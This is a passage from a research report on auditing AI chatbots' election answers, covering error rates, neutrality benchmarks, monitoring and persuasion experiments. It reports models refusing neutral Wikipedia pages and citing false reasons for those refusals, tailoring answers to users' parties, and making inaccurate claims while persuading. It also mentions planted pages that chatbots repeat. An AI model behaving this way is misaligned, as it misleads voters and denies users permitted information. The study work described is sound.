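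| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated or wrong, English | 12% |
| IFPG, in KJZZ | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate, voting logistics | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated, wrong or incomplete, English | 29% |
| Demos, in Local Government Lawyer | March 2026 | Any factual error | 34.1% |
| Forum AI, in The Star | Published May 2026 | Any factual error, election answers | 36% |
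| Forum AI, in Arab News | Autumn 2026 | Any factual error, election answers | almost 40% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated, wrong or incomplete, Spanish | 45% |
| Forum AI, in The Star | Published May 2026 | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources, election answers | 90% |

The definition of failure has the clearest effect on the failure rate, because it can change the rate even when the answers stay the same. De la Fuente and colleagues report a rate of 12 or 29 percent for the same English answers, depending on whether incomplete answers count as failures. Forum AI's two spring figures, 36 and 90 percent, also come from one set of answers.

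Forum AI failed an answer if it was wrong, politically slanted or badly sourced. If 36 percent of answers contain a factual error, 64 percent pass the accuracy test. Suppose that political slant and bad sourcing each affect 60 percent of answers, and that the three problems occur independently. Then about 10 percent of answers (0.64 × 0.40 × 0.40) pass all three tests, and about 90 percent fail.

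Forum AI breaks down the failures for all subjects together, but not for elections alone. About 30 percent of answers had a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15 percent cited foreign state-controlled media. If these failures were independent, about 55 percent of answers would fail at least one test. Even if no answer failed more than one test, only about 70 percent would fail. Election answers must therefore have been slanted or badly sourced much more often than answers on other subjects, unless Forum AI counted more kinds of source as bad. More than 45 percent of all answers cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank, but Forum AI writes that such citations are not automatically a problem.

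Regardless of independence, if 90 percent of election answers failed and 36 percent contained an error, then 54 percent failed without any factual error that the judges could find. The headline figure therefore doesn't mean that chatbots are wrong about elections nine times in ten.

Mistakes by the AI judges could also raise the total. The judges agreed with the experts 86 percent of the time. If they misjudged 14 percent of sound answers and 14 percent of faulty ones, they would report errors in 36 percent of answers when the true rate was about 31 percent. This correction is only illustrative, since the 86 percent may not apply to factual errors in particular.

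Longer answers are also more likely to be counted as having "at least one error". If each factual claim has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has about a 10 percent chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has about a 33 percent chance. States United asked for election dates, which take a sentence, while Forum AI asked about politics and policy, which can take several paragraphs. Answer length may also help explain why a Brennan Center study of conspiracy theories found a factual error in 32.5 percent of answers, as reported in Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026).

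De la Fuente and colleagues picked states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, and they warn against treating the results as typical of the whole country.

Differences between audits run at different times do not necessarily show that chatbots have improved or worsened. The error rates States United measured fell to zero between autumn 2025 and early 2026, but IFPG found ChatGPT wrong or outdated on one voting question in ten that October. Developers had released new models in between, and IFPG had asked different questions, so the two results do not form a trend. In Britain, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that ChatGPT-4o answered 78 percent of questions correctly in a test before the 2024 general election, whereas Demos found errors in 46.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers in 2026. ChatGPT could have improved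 a great deal and still produced these figures if Demos's questions about individual constituencies were harder.

Even the ranking of products changes from one audit to another. Grok had the most errors on elections in Forum AI's spring round. In Demos's audit, it had the fewest of the four services whose figures Robinson reports, at about 9 percent. A voter choosing a chatbot, or a regulator deciding which company to investigate, would draw opposite conclusions about Grok depending on which audit they read.

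### What zero errors can mean

States United found no errors in its 2026 round, but the true error rate could still be above zero. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest error rate that remains reasonably plausible. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, or about 0.7 percent for 402 answers.

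Not all 402 answers could be checked for false statements, because some were only lists of links. These included all 79 answers from one of the Google accounts and some of the answers collected in a private browser window. That leaves at most 323 written answers and an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.9 percent. If each of the roughly twenty million American adults who use chatbots for election information asked one question, an error rate of 0.9 percent would still produce about 180,000 wrong answers.

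The answers were not independent either. States United repeated a little over thirty distinct questions, counting each state and office separately. If a chatbot answers a question correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the tenth correct answer adds less information than the first. If repeated answers always agreed, a product tested on thirty-three questions would have only thirty-three useful results, and the bound would rise to about 9 percent. The true bound is somewhere between that figure and the one that assumes independent answers.

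The improvement since 2025 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2026 round included questions that are hard to get wrong, such as where the nearest polling place is, which chatbots usually answer by referring voters to the state's lookup tool. A fairer comparison would use only the three questions and three states that appeared in both rounds. The result also covers only the kinds of facts that States United checked, so it does not contradict the errors that de la Fuente and colleagues found a few months later when they asked about signature deadlines and witness requirements.

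### The dispute over API testing

Anthropic's complaint that IFPG had partly tested Claude through the API resembled objections that other developers made in 2024. Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* reports that a Meta spokesman called the AI Democracy Projects' findings "meaningless" because the researchers had tested a developer model that the public would not use. Google objected more mildly that the researchers had reached Gemini through a third-party service instead of its consumer app.

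Election features in the consumer products give this objection some force. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) describe several in *AI Election Policy* but did not test how well the features work. Claude shows a banner that directs voters to TurboVote, a resource run by Democracy Works. OpenAI works with the same organisation to supply accurate answers about voting procedures.

These features affect an audit in different ways. According to KJZZ, when someone asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, it gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. A TurboVote banner would leave that answer unchanged, but a cautious voter who saw it might check the deadlines. An API test could measure Claude's error rate correctly and still overstate the risk to voters. If official data reaches ChatGPT's answers in the app but not through the API, an API test would overstate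 the error rate as well.

IFPG's reply relies on its internal comparison of the API and the web version, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many questions IFPG tested. If it had asked 100 questions each way and found a third of the answers wrong both times, the true error rates could still differ by about 13 points because of chance, for example 33 percent through the API and 20 percent on the web. IFPG could strengthen its case by publishing the paired answers, and Anthropic could strengthen its own by running the same questions through its app and publishing the results.

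De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their audit. They tested five of the six models through an API with web search, and typed the questions for Meta's Muse Spark into its chatbot by hand. Muse Spark had the lowest English score of the six, so testing the consumer product does not always give a better result. However, its score is not directly comparable with the others because the method differed.

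States United avoided the problem by using ChatGPT and Google search as a voter would. But its researchers collected only about 900 answers in two rounds, while Forum AI's automated system graded more than 12,000. An auditor could combine the two methods by asking most questions through the API and repeating a random sample in the app. If the sample showed a consistent difference, the auditor could adjust the API results for it.

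### Errors that could cost a vote

IFPG judged that fewer than half of the faulty answers on voting logistics could have misled a voter. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, also distinguished inaccuracy from potential harm in an earlier test of chatbot answers about voting with a disability. It found that more than a third of the answers included false information and a quarter could dissuade or prevent someone from voting.

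It isn't always clear which answers could affect someone's ability to vote. De la Fuente and colleagues write that the 12 percent of English answers that were outdated or wrong could do so. But their grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. If incomplete answers are included, the share rises to 29 percent.

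A four-level scale would make the distinction clearer. It extends IFPG's two categories and rates each answer by what would happen to a voter who followed it.

| Level | Result for the voter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmless | Votes as planned | A wrong turnout figure for the last election |
| 2. Obstacle | Can still vote, but faces a needless difficulty and may give up | Models told Minnesotans that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, when any adult US citizen will do |
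| 3. Recoverable | The plan fails, but another way to vote remains | Gemini gave Pennsylvanians a date a week too late for requesting a mail ballot, but a healthy voter could still go to the polls |
| 4. Lost vote | Cannot cast a ballot that counts | Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late |

How serious an error is often depends on its direction. If a chatbot gives a deadline that is a week too late, a voter who relies on it can miss the chance to vote. If the date is a week too early, most voters will act sooner, although someone who asks between the false deadline and the real one may wrongly conclude that it is too late. A grader who marks both dates "inaccurate" does not record this difference.

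The same answer can also affect voters differently. Gemini's wrong Pennsylvania deadline moves from level 3 to level 4 for someone too ill to reach a polling place. Auditors should grade an answer by its effect on the voter with the fewest alternatives, because that person depends most on accurate information. They can grade omissions on the same scale. A voter without the required ID may still be able to cast a provisional ballot, which officials count later if the voter proves eligible. If the chatbot leaves out that option, the voter may lose the chance to cast a ballot that would have counted.

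False claims about candidates need a separate scale, because they affect whom people vote for rather than whether they can vote. The false expenses scandal in Demos's test could have turned a voter against an innocent candidate. It is more serious than Claude's false claim, in Forum AI's autumn audit, that Representative Don Davis was a former school superintendent, but both would count equally in a rate of answers with "at least one factual error".

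None of these audits followed real voters, so none can show how many people lost a vote because of a chatbot. They can measure how often a product gives an answer that would cause someone relying on it to lose their vote, but this takes a large sample. If 1 percent of a model's answers were at level 4, an audit with 150 independent answers would have about a 22 percent chance of finding none. To compare products on these errors, auditors would need many more answers from each, or a set of questions concentrated on deadlines, eligibility and the rules for correcting a ballot.

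## Benchmarks of political neutrality and repeated monitoring

A chatbot can get every date and name right and still favour one candidate, for example by describing her policies more warmly than her rival's. To detect this, an auditor needs a standard of neutrality as well as a list of correct facts, but researchers and developers disagree about what that standard should be.

### Three standards of neutrality

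Suppose a voter asks whether her state should require photo ID at polling places to prevent fraud. If neutrality means equal treatment, the chatbot should make the cases for and against equally well. If it means accuracy, the chatbot should tell her that proven cases of one voter impersonating another are very rare, which weakens the fraud-prevention argument. If it means matching public opinion, the answer should favor requiring ID, because large majorities of Americans support it.

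No single answer can meet all three standards. An answer that presents fraud as common for the sake of balance misrepresents the evidence, but one that follows the evidence will look biased to a reader who expects two equally strong cases. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which optimising models for truthfulness gave them a left-leaning bias, so a developer that removes the bias may also make its model less truthful. They doubt that neutrality serves the public when misinformation is more common on the political right. A conservative could reply that choosing which claims to check is already a political decision.

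Much of the conflict disappears if the chatbot splits the voter's question in two. How often fraud happens is a factual matter, so accuracy should govern there. Whether preventing a few fraudulent votes is worth turning away some eligible voters is a question of values, so equal treatment makes more sense. Public opinion is the weakest of the three standards, because the answer would change with the polls and minorities would hear less of their own case. Comparing models' answers with opinion polls can still show whose views the models represent badly. Metaxa and Engler describe a 2023 paper that found larger gaps for some groups, including older and widowed Americans.

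Developers have chosen different standards. Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", which is closest to equal treatment. It tests Claude with an automated evaluation and has published the code, so outsiders can run it. According to Prem and Kshirsagar, it also trains Claude not to volunteer political opinions. OpenAI says ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and pursues this mainly through "objectivity", which is closer to accuracy. Google describes its tools as "reliable, neutral" and offering "a range of perspectives", which combines the two standards that conflict over voter ID.

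A developer that tests its own product chooses the standard, the questions and the grader. A good score shows that the product meets the developer's definition of neutrality, but the same answers could score poorly under another definition.

### Passing on a party's position

The benchmark in *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model conveys a party's position from a text that the researchers supply. This is narrower than testing neutrality on every political question.

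The positions come from two voting guides for the 2025 national elections, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Netherlands' StemWijzer. Each guide publishes the parties' answers to a list of policy statements and the reasons they gave. Voters respond to the same statements to see which parties they agree with. Peters and colleagues used 485 positions from seven German and eight Dutch parties. An AI model rewrote each party's reasons as four to six sentences in the third person, beginning with a plain statement of support, opposition or neutrality.

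As a baseline, they then gave each passage to three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash) and asked for the party's position. They repeated the question under five altered conditions that imitate what can go wrong when a chatbot searches the web. The table shows the scores for Germany, averaged across the three models.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it should do | Score |
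|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One clear passage | State the position | 97% |
| Noisy | The passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | State the position | within 1 point of baseline |
| Counterfactual | The view of a distant party that disagrees, under this party's name | State the position in the text | within 1 point of baseline |
| Absent | No passage | Say that the evidence is missing | 86% |
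| Vague | A version rewritten to hide the position | Say that the position is unclear | 85% |
| Contradictory | The passage and another with the opposite view | Report both and point out the conflict | 80% |

Three smaller models from other companies graded the answers by responding yes or no to up to thirteen questions, and the majority decided. Some questions concern faithfulness, such as whether the answer adds claims that aren't in the text. Others concern impartiality, such as whether it praises the party or softens its rhetoric. The rest concern calibration, meaning whether the answer is as confident as the evidence allows. The right behaviour depends on the condition, so a separate rule turns each yes or no into a pass or fail. For example, a definite answer passes at baseline but fails when the passage is vague.

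Impartiality scored highest, at 98 percent, and calibration lowest, at 85 percent. The models rarely praised or criticised a party, but they often sounded more certain than the evidence justified. When passages contradicted each other in the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever came first. Claude mentioned both but covered neither fully. The preference for the first passage did not recur in the Dutch test, so it may depend on the parties or the language.

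When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time and scored 100 percent. Claude scored 83 percent and Qwen 74 percent because they often stated that they had no evidence and then answered from memory. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93 percent of the time, and Qwen's did so 79 percent of the time.

Polistemics therefore marks down many correct answers. It also gives full marks for false answers in the counterfactual condition, where a model passes by attributing to a party a view that the party rejects. This condition reasonably tests whether a model follows the evidence it is given, but a high score does not show that a product would resist planted material. It may even be a warning sign, because campaigns and foreign operators that plant pages for chatbots to read rely on chatbots repeating whatever text they find.

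No human graders checked the judges' verdicts. The judges agreed least about softened rhetoric, where all three gave the same verdict on only 76 percent of answers. The scoring also weights every question equally, so a small unsupported detail can lower the score as much as an invented central argument.

### How much one weak condition costs

Peters and colleagues combine the results into one index in two steps. For each condition, they take the ordinary average of the faithfulness, impartiality and calibration scores. They then take the geometric mean across conditions, which they chose because it rewards consistency and penalises a weakness in one place. For six conditions with scores *s*₁ to *s*₆, the geometric mean is the sixth root of their product:

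G = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ × *s*₄ × *s*₅ × *s*₆)^(1/6)

The penalty is small unless a score is very low. Suppose a model scores 95 in five conditions and does worse in the sixth.

| Score in the sixth condition | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| 10 | 80.8 | 65.3 |
| 0 | 79.2 | 0 |

If the low score is 80, the geometric mean is only 0.2 points below the ordinary average, but if it is 50, the gap is about 2 points, which can change a ranking. A model that scored 86 in every condition would rank below the uneven model on the ordinary average (86 against 87.5) but above it on the geometric mean (86 against 85.4).

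The choice between an ordinary average and a geometric mean hardly matters for the real German scores. If the noisy and counterfactual conditions each scored 96.5, the ordinary average of the six conditions would be 90.2 and the geometric mean 89.9. Raising the contradictory score from 80 to the baseline's 97 would add only about 3 points to the index.

The ordinary average within each condition hides more. A hypothetical model that scores 98 on faithfulness and impartiality but only 50 on calibration gets 82 for that condition. If it scores 95 in the other five conditions, its index is 92.7 percent, higher than Claude's 91.8, GPT-5.4's 91.3 and Qwen's 86.6. A regulator or newspaper that compared only these figures would not learn that GPT-5.4 was perfect when evidence was missing, or that it varied more between the altered conditions than the other two models. The separate condition scores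 are more useful, since good answers to other people don't help a voter who gets a bad one.

### Hiding the party's name

A model might treat two parties differently because their texts differ or because of its associations with their names. To separate these explanations, Peters and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Party A" and reran the baseline and vague conditions.

The clearest effect in Germany was on softened rhetoric. The far-right AfD's rhetoric lost more intensity than any other party's when the parties were named, and it improved most when the names were removed. The centre-left SPD's changed least. Since the passages were otherwise the same, the names must have contributed to the difference. Softening could help a radical party by making it more acceptable to voters, or harm it if its supporters no longer see what sets it apart.

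The overall level of softening is hard to interpret because the AI model that prepared the passages also made them more emphatic. Words such as "absolutely" and "massively" became about twice as common, so a model that toned down a passage may have brought it closer to what the party wrote. The added emphasis matters less for the comparison with hidden names, which used the same passages both times.

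With vague passages, hiding the names slightly improved most parties' scores. The exception was BSW, founded only in 2024, whose scores fell clearly with GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Peters and colleagues suggest that models have stronger expectations about established parties, which may help them recognize unclear evidence but also lead them to fill gaps from memory. The researchers inferred this from patterns in the answers and did not measure it directly. When the passage was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points lower than for the other parties, mainly because the model answered from memory. At baseline, where the evidence was clear, every German party scored between 94 and 99 percent, so a test using only clear evidence would have found almost no unequal treatment.

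### Matching voters to parties

A model that reports each party's position well may still give bad advice about which party to choose. In October 2025, before the general election, the Dutch data protection authority tested this by comparing ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat with StemWijzer and another voting guide, Kieskompas. Euronews (2025) reports that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. Good advice should usually have named the party that each profile came from.

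Chatbots ranked the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV at 30 percent and GroenLinks-PvdA at 25 percent, presumably rounded down. The chatbots hardly ever suggested some parties, including the Christian democratic CDA, even when the profile matched them perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

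The advice failed all three standards of neutrality. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so with equal numbers of profiles for each party, any two should have come first about 13 percent of the time. The advice was also inaccurate, because it missed perfect matches. And it didn't follow public opinion, because the chatbots rarely named the conservative VVD, which had won 24 seats, one fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA.

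The authority explained in Dutch News that the chatbots sent left-wing voters to one party and right-wing voters to the other. For instance, a voter who wanted lower taxes but supported the European Union might be told about the PVV and never about a closer match. This error is serious in a country with many parties, but a US test with two main candidates might not reveal it.

The voting guides are an imperfect benchmark because their makers choose the statements and the matching method. Those choices could explain some disagreement between similar parties, but they could hardly explain why a few parties were almost absent from the results.

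### Answers that depend on the user

The Dutch authority wrote its own voter profiles, but chatbots often store facts from real users' earlier conversations. These facts can change a political answer even when the user doesn't mention them.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the last four days before the US midterms, 160 people in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension ask questions through their ChatGPT accounts. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with the memory setting hidden.

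ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory, so a difference between answers with and without memory counts as an effect of memory only if it is larger than the difference between two answers without memory. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The 0.1-point effect is small, and it would take persuasion experiments to show whether it changes anyone's mind. But it is systematic, a test with a blank account would miss it completely, and it fits the worry that chatbots reinforce what users already believe.

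Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, found much larger effects on which sources models cited in a laboratory experiment. He asked six models questions about the midterms, keeping the search results the same and changing only the stored memory. When the memory included a preference for a publisher, the models cited that publisher among their first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. When it included distrust of mainstream media, citations shifted politically to the right, and the share going to sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories rose by 6.3 percentage points.

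The two results are compatible. Hagar wrote short, explicit memories and used an open-source system in which he could see everything the model received. The Princeton participants' accounts held whatever ChatGPT had saved, which may have had little to do with news or politics. Hagar's experiment shows how memory can affect a citation list, but the Princeton audit is better evidence of how it affected ordinary users that week.

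### Asking the same questions again

A neutrality score describes a product only as it was when tested, and developers may change the model, system prompt, filters or search tool the next day. Nobody can later find out what the product would have told voters on a given day unless someone asked at the time. Metaxa and Engler therefore call for longitudinal monitoring, in which researchers ask the same questions at regular intervals and keep the answers.

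In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) describe the largest attempt to monitor models repeatedly during an election. They wrote 573 questions about the 2024 US presidential election and 22 variations in wording, which produced more than 12,000 prompts. Some variations added an instruction, such as to explain the reasoning, and others added a fact about the user, such as "I am a Democrat". The researchers gave the prompts to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024.

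Their design helps separate changes in the models from changes in the world. Some questions have stable answers, such as the main dates in the electoral process, while others depend on events, such as the controversies surrounding a candidate. If the answers to stable questions change, the model or the system around it has probably changed. Some of the models had no internet access, so the day's news could have affected their answers only if the developer had altered something.

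To compare millions of answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how much those numbers changed over time. They found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced model updates, but others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but affected many questions. The method detects changes in the answers, but someone still has to read them to decide whether they became more or less neutral.

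Polityka's *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA*, a Polish press account of the study, reports that on 3 September 2024, models from OpenAI and Anthropic changed their answers about polls and election predictions at almost the same time and in similar ways. The researchers suspected that the companies had quietly adjusted their safeguards for the campaign but could not confirm it.

The models also adapted their answers to what users said about themselves. Polityka reports that when asked about health care, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stressed wider access if the user identified as a Democrat and market solutions if the user identified as a Republican. Gemini models were the most sensitive to such statements, followed by Claude and then GPT models.

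*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals. Every two weeks, it asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and records which pages they refuse to repeat. Wikipedia suits this test because its neutral tone gives a model little reason to refuse other than the topic. The test can reveal subjects that a developer has started to treat as sensitive, but it doesn't measure answers to voters' questions.

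GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent, which is consistent with OpenAI's announcement that the newer model would refuse less. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about US political figures, with Joe Biden first, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

AI Watchman also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent while Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication. Metaxa and Engler report that the rate returned to normal a week later.

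These percentages are based on only a few pages. The abortion spike consisted of two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". A topic has no more than about ten pages, so the rise on Israel may have involved four. AI Watchman also queries each system about each page only once per round, and it tracks 52 categories on five systems, which gives 260 refusal rates. If chance caused a spike in 1 percent of them, each round would produce two or three false alarms.

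Dai and colleagues checked for this by repeating some prompts 100 times with GPT-4.1, which had shown a similar rise in refusals on abortion a week after GPT-5. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. They concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. The last result shows that a single answer can mislead, since a page that the model refuses three times in four has a one in four chance of looking acceptable in any one test.

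Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, but this is expensive. The 2024 election study produced more than 16 million answers, according to Polityka, and repeating each prompt twenty times would have produced more than 320 million. Researchers on a fixed budget have to choose between more questions, more frequent rounds and more repetitions. For an election, it makes sense to ask a small set of important questions many times a day and run the broad survey once a week.

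Monitoring through an API can also miss what voters see in the app, and so can other audits. CITP Blog's report on the midterms cites the LLM Election Observatory, another audit of political answers, as an example of work that does not consider how people really use chatbots.

### A policy decision or a technical change

A second Princeton audit shows how hard it is to explain a change, even with a careful design. About a week after the midterms, the researchers repeated their test with 167 users from the same five states. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers to requests for advice, up from 2 of 576 before the election. Most of the candidates it named were Democrats. The share of answers to requests for advice that cited Democracy Works, OpenAI's partner for official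 voting information, fell from 78 percent before the election to zero afterwards.

ChatGPT may have answered more freely after the election because OpenAI decided to relax its rules, or because the link to Democracy Works switched off automatically when there was no longer an election to give information about. The researchers had also changed the questions from "who should I vote for" to "who should I have voted for", which a filter for voting advice might not detect. Using the old question for half the users and the new one for the other half would have tested this last explanation. It couldn't have separated the first two, because both would produce the same answers.

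Comparing models doesn't show why their behavior changed either. GPT-4.1 refused more pages about Israel in August 2025, while GPT-5 did not. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model, but an unintended side effect of an unrelated update to GPT-4.1 would look the same from outside. Similarly, the simultaneous shift of 3 September 2024 might have occurred because two competitors reacted to the same stage of the campaign, or because a search tool that the researchers had connected to both companies' models changed.

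The models' own explanations do not help identify why they refused, because a refusal message is generated text that need not describe the cause. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70 percent of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it repeated a longer article in more than 380 instances.

This uncertainty limits what monitoring can prove about a governance failure, since responsibility for a slant depends partly on whether someone chose it. Either way, the company could have found the change, because it knows what it altered and when. Developers often announce new models but, according to Metaxa and Engler, are inconsistent about disclosing changes to system prompts. A public, dated log of changes to models, prompts, filters and search tools would let researchers match shifts in the answers to their causes. If a shift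 matched nothing in the log, researchers could ask the company to explain it before the election.

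## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers favour one candidate, but not whether those answers change anyone's mind. The slight slant that Princeton's researchers found in ChatGPT's answers when memory was on might sway many voters or none. To find out, researchers have to measure how people respond to the answers as well as analyse the text.

### How a persuasion experiment works

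In most of these experiments, researchers first ask participants how strongly they agree with a statement or prefer a candidate, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign participants to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group talks with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, while the control group does something unrelated, such as chatting with a model about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone answers the original question again.

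Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the treatment group rises to 52 and the control group to 42. The control group's 2-point rise measures how much people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the argument, so the argument's effect is 10 points, not 12. A follow-up survey weeks or months later shows how much of the effect remains.

Some studies report the share of people who support a policy rather than how far people move on a rating scale, and the two measures can give different results. A voter can move from 20 to 45 on the scale and still be opposed, while a move of only four points, from 48 to 52, changes a voter's side. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes opposition voters moving by "10 percentage points or more", which is a shift in how people rated candidates or policies and does not mean that one voter in ten switched.

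### Arguing for a candidate

Lin and colleagues applied the design to three national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). In the US part, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then chatted with a model that advocated for one of the two candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

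*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100 after three rounds of messages. The model had more effect on opponents of its candidate than on supporters. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

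The shifts were larger elsewhere, at about ten points in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American. One plausible explanation is that Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade and had little left to learn, while few voters had a settled view on psychedelics. The experiments did not test this, but if it is right, chatbots would have more influence in local contests and referendums than in presidential races.

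David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported changing how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

Lin and colleagues examined 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of successful persuasion. Most of the facts were accurate. But in all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, even though both had instructions to stay truthful. A campaign using such a model could therefore mislead voters unintentionally unless its staff checked the model's claims.

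### What makes a model more persuasive

Lin and colleagues showed that a model can persuade voters. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, examined why some models are more persuasive than others. The study had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Many of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Metaxa and Engler cited this study for its trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

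A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points on the 0–100 scale, while a 200-word message written by the same model moved them 6.1 points. The researchers then varied the models and their instructions.

| What the researchers changed | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
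| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Training a chatbot to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, by contrast, made it almost no more persuasive.

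The model received participants' stated views and, in some versions, details such as age, gender and party. No version of personalisation added more than one point. This result weighs against the common fear that AI will win elections by tailoring arguments to each voter's profile, though years of browsing history or stored conversations might add more.

Ordinary updates can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were similar in scale. The difference, which OpenAI may not have intended, is about as large as Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

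The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, using AI models and professional fact-checkers, and found that models with the most information in their replies were the most convincing and the most error-prone. This is to be expected when a system selects replies for their predicted effect on belief, because it will favor a false claim as much as a true one if both are equally persuasive. Vargiu and Nai report that when the researchers combined every method, the estimated effect reached 16 points on average and 26 among people who initially disagreed.

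A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect.

### Differences between seven models

The newest models in the *Science* experiments dated from spring 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, on 19,145 Americans and compared the models with real campaign advertisements. The two issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the study measured the share of people who ended up supporting the position the model argued for.

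In the first experiment, in August 2025, conversations with the models raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. In the minimum wage test, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers therefore took an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. This put the video's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models.

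The typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, which takes a few minutes to read, so part of the models' lead over the adverts may reflect longer exposure. The comparison is still useful to a campaign deciding what to pay for, but it does not show that a minute with a chatbot persuades more than a minute of video.

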